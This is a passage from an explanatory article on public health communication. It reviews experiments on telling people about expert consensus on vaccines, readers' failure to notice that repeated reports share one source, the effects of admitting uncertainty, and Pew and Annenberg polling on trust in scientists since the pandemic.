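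The estimate is still imprecise. It was 3.5 points with the team's pre-planned statistical adjustments, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.4 to 6.6. Adjusting for chance differences between the groups at the start raised it to 4.4. Only 24 per cent of the doctors contacted had answered the original survey, so vaccine enthusiasts might have been over-represented, but about 88 per cent of Czech doctors later chose to be vaccinated.

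Health experiments elsewhere have had mixed results. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015) reports that a message about medical agreement weakened Americans' belief in a link between vaccines and autism, but the sample was fairly small and unrepresentative. In Poland, Czarnek and Kossowska told people in December 2021 that 97 per cent of medical scientists believe COVID-19 vaccines are safe. Participants' estimates of agreement rose by about 9 points and were still about 6 points higher a week later, but their attitudes to the vaccines did not consistently change. A second experiment in June 2022, with 1,051 people, again raised the estimates but found no significant effect on attitudes or on willingness to be vaccinated.

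Kause and Schmid (2025), in *Expert Consensus Messaging as a Lever Against Vaccination Misinformation*, told Germans about expert agreement on a vaccine for an invented disease, then showed them false claims about it. In the full sample of 1,020, the message neither made the claims less convincing nor increased willingness to have the vaccine. The expected pattern did appear among people who correctly answered a question checking that they had taken in the message, but they may differ from the rest in other ways.

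These results conflict less than they seem to. In a population where about 72 per cent have had a vaccine, a rise of 4 percentage points is an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which is typical of the effect consensus messages have on belief. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 3,900 people to detect an effect of that size reliably, so the Polish and German experiments could easily have missed it.

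Timing may have mattered as well. The Czechs saw the charts before they had to decide whether to get vaccinated. By December 2021, any Pole who wanted a vaccine had been able to get one for months, and those still without one had probably made up their minds. The Czech message also described the views of doctors, whom people know and consult, and came from a survey by the doctors' professional body. In the first Polish experiment, 134 of the 754 participants found the message they were shown hard to believe.

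An effect of this size can still be worthwhile. If eight million adults saw such a message and responded as the Czechs did, about 320,000 more would get vaccinated, at very little cost.

### Five reports, one source

These experiments told people how many experts agree. More often, people judge this from the number of reports they come across, and a single study can produce dozens of reports. In 2019, Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil tested whether readers distinguish between several reports of one source and reports of several sources. People read several articles that reached the same conclusion about a country's economy. In one version, each article cited a different original source, and in another, they all cited the same one. Readers were equally confident in the conclusion in both cases, even though copied reports add little evidence. They made this mistake even right after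 saying that several independent sources are more believable than one.

Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes partly defended these readers in 2022. They suspected that people could not tell whether the sources were independent. Economists at two banks, for instance, may rely on the same official statistics. When the researchers made clear that the sources had gathered separate data, people did give more weight to the true consensus. The illusion therefore seems to come partly from missing information. A journalist could supply it in one sentence by saying that four reports of a new finding all describe the same trial.

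Real news stories seldom include that sentence. A claim can look like broad agreement when many outlets have copied it from one press release, or when one group of critics keeps repeating it.

### Overstated agreement and reversed advice

An experiment on persuasion can't show whether the message is true. If people raise their estimates of expert agreement when told that 97 per cent of experts agree, they may well do so even if the real figure is 70. An exaggerated claim could therefore persuade people at first and cause trouble later, when the evidence or the advice changes.

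Eleonore Batteux and colleagues imitated this sequence in an experiment with 328 British adults, published in 2022. Some read a government announcement that presented a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness as certain, and others read one that presented it as uncertain. Everyone then read conflicting information. Trust in the government and willingness to have the vaccine fell more among those who had read the confident announcement. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation, which is large compared with the effects of consensus messages. The announcements were imaginary and the sample was small, but the result suggests that officials might have lost less trust when they changed their advice on masks if they had said early in 2020 that they were unsure.

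Reviews of earlier research suggest that admitting uncertainty usually costs little, depending on what kind it is. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 48 experiments into four types:

- **Deficient uncertainty** is a gap in what scientists know.
- **Technical uncertainty** is imprecision in a measurement, such as a margin of error.
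- **Scientific uncertainty** is the general point that all science is provisional.
- **Consensus uncertainty** is disagreement among scientists.

Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from reports of disagreement. Giving a margin of error generally did no harm and sometimes helped. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published experiments the same year, including one on the BBC News website, and found that a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague statements such as "there is some uncertainty" reduced it more.

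The audience's existing opinions matter too. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected people to dislike caveats on evidence that supports what they already think and to welcome them on evidence that contradicts it. A health agency that admits doubts about a vaccine may therefore disappoint its supporters and gain some credit with sceptics. *A Systematic Review of Communication Interventions for Countering Vaccine Misinformation* similarly finds that speaking with certainty about a vaccine's effects or risks can backfire, though it lists statements of scientific consensus among the promising approaches.

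The two findings are compatible. An agency can say that nearly all specialists recommend a vaccine and also give the probable range of its effectiveness. Disagreement among specialists is harder to handle. Disclosing it damages credibility more than disclosing other kinds of uncertainty, but hiding it risks a larger loss of credibility if it becomes public.

### Did the pandemic reduce trust in scientists?

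Trust in scientists is fairly high worldwide. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries between late 2022 and mid-2023, and published the results in 2025. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average fell below the midpoint. However, only 42 per cent thought that scientists pay attention to the views of others. The study has no comparable figures from before the pandemic, so it can't show whether trust had fallen.

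American polls do go back far enough. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report surveys by the Pew Research Center on how many people are at least fairly confident that scientists serve the public interest:

| | April 2020 | December 2021 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 85% | 63% | 65% |
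| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 91% | about 90% | 90% |

Overall confidence fell to a low of 73 per cent in 2023 and has recovered a little. It had already been 86 per cent in January 2019, so the fall was not just the end of a brief surge of enthusiasm in April 2020.

Polls can't establish whether reversed advice and overconfident experts caused the fall in confidence. Everybody lived through the pandemic, so there is no control group, and the mask reversals came in the same two years as school closures, vaccine mandates and a presidential election. Reversals alone can't explain the fall, because Democrats heard the same experts change the same advice and their confidence hardly moved. The reversals may still have mattered to people who already resented the restrictions, or who heard politicians and broadcasters they trusted describe each change as proof of dishonesty.

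Question wording also limits what the polls can show. In February 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 70 per cent of Americans had at least a moderate amount of trust in scientists to act in the interests of "people like you". This is 7 points below Pew's latest figure, but the two organisations asked different questions and offered different answer options, so the gap is not evidence of a decline over the winter.

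The Annenberg survey found almost as much trust in scientists who work on vaccines (69 per cent) as in medical scientists (72 per cent), despite political attacks on vaccines. Yet in December 2025 the same centre had reported that Americans had become less confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was safe and effective. People can keep trusting vaccine scientists while becoming less sure of a particular vaccine, perhaps because they no longer know what those scientists think of it.
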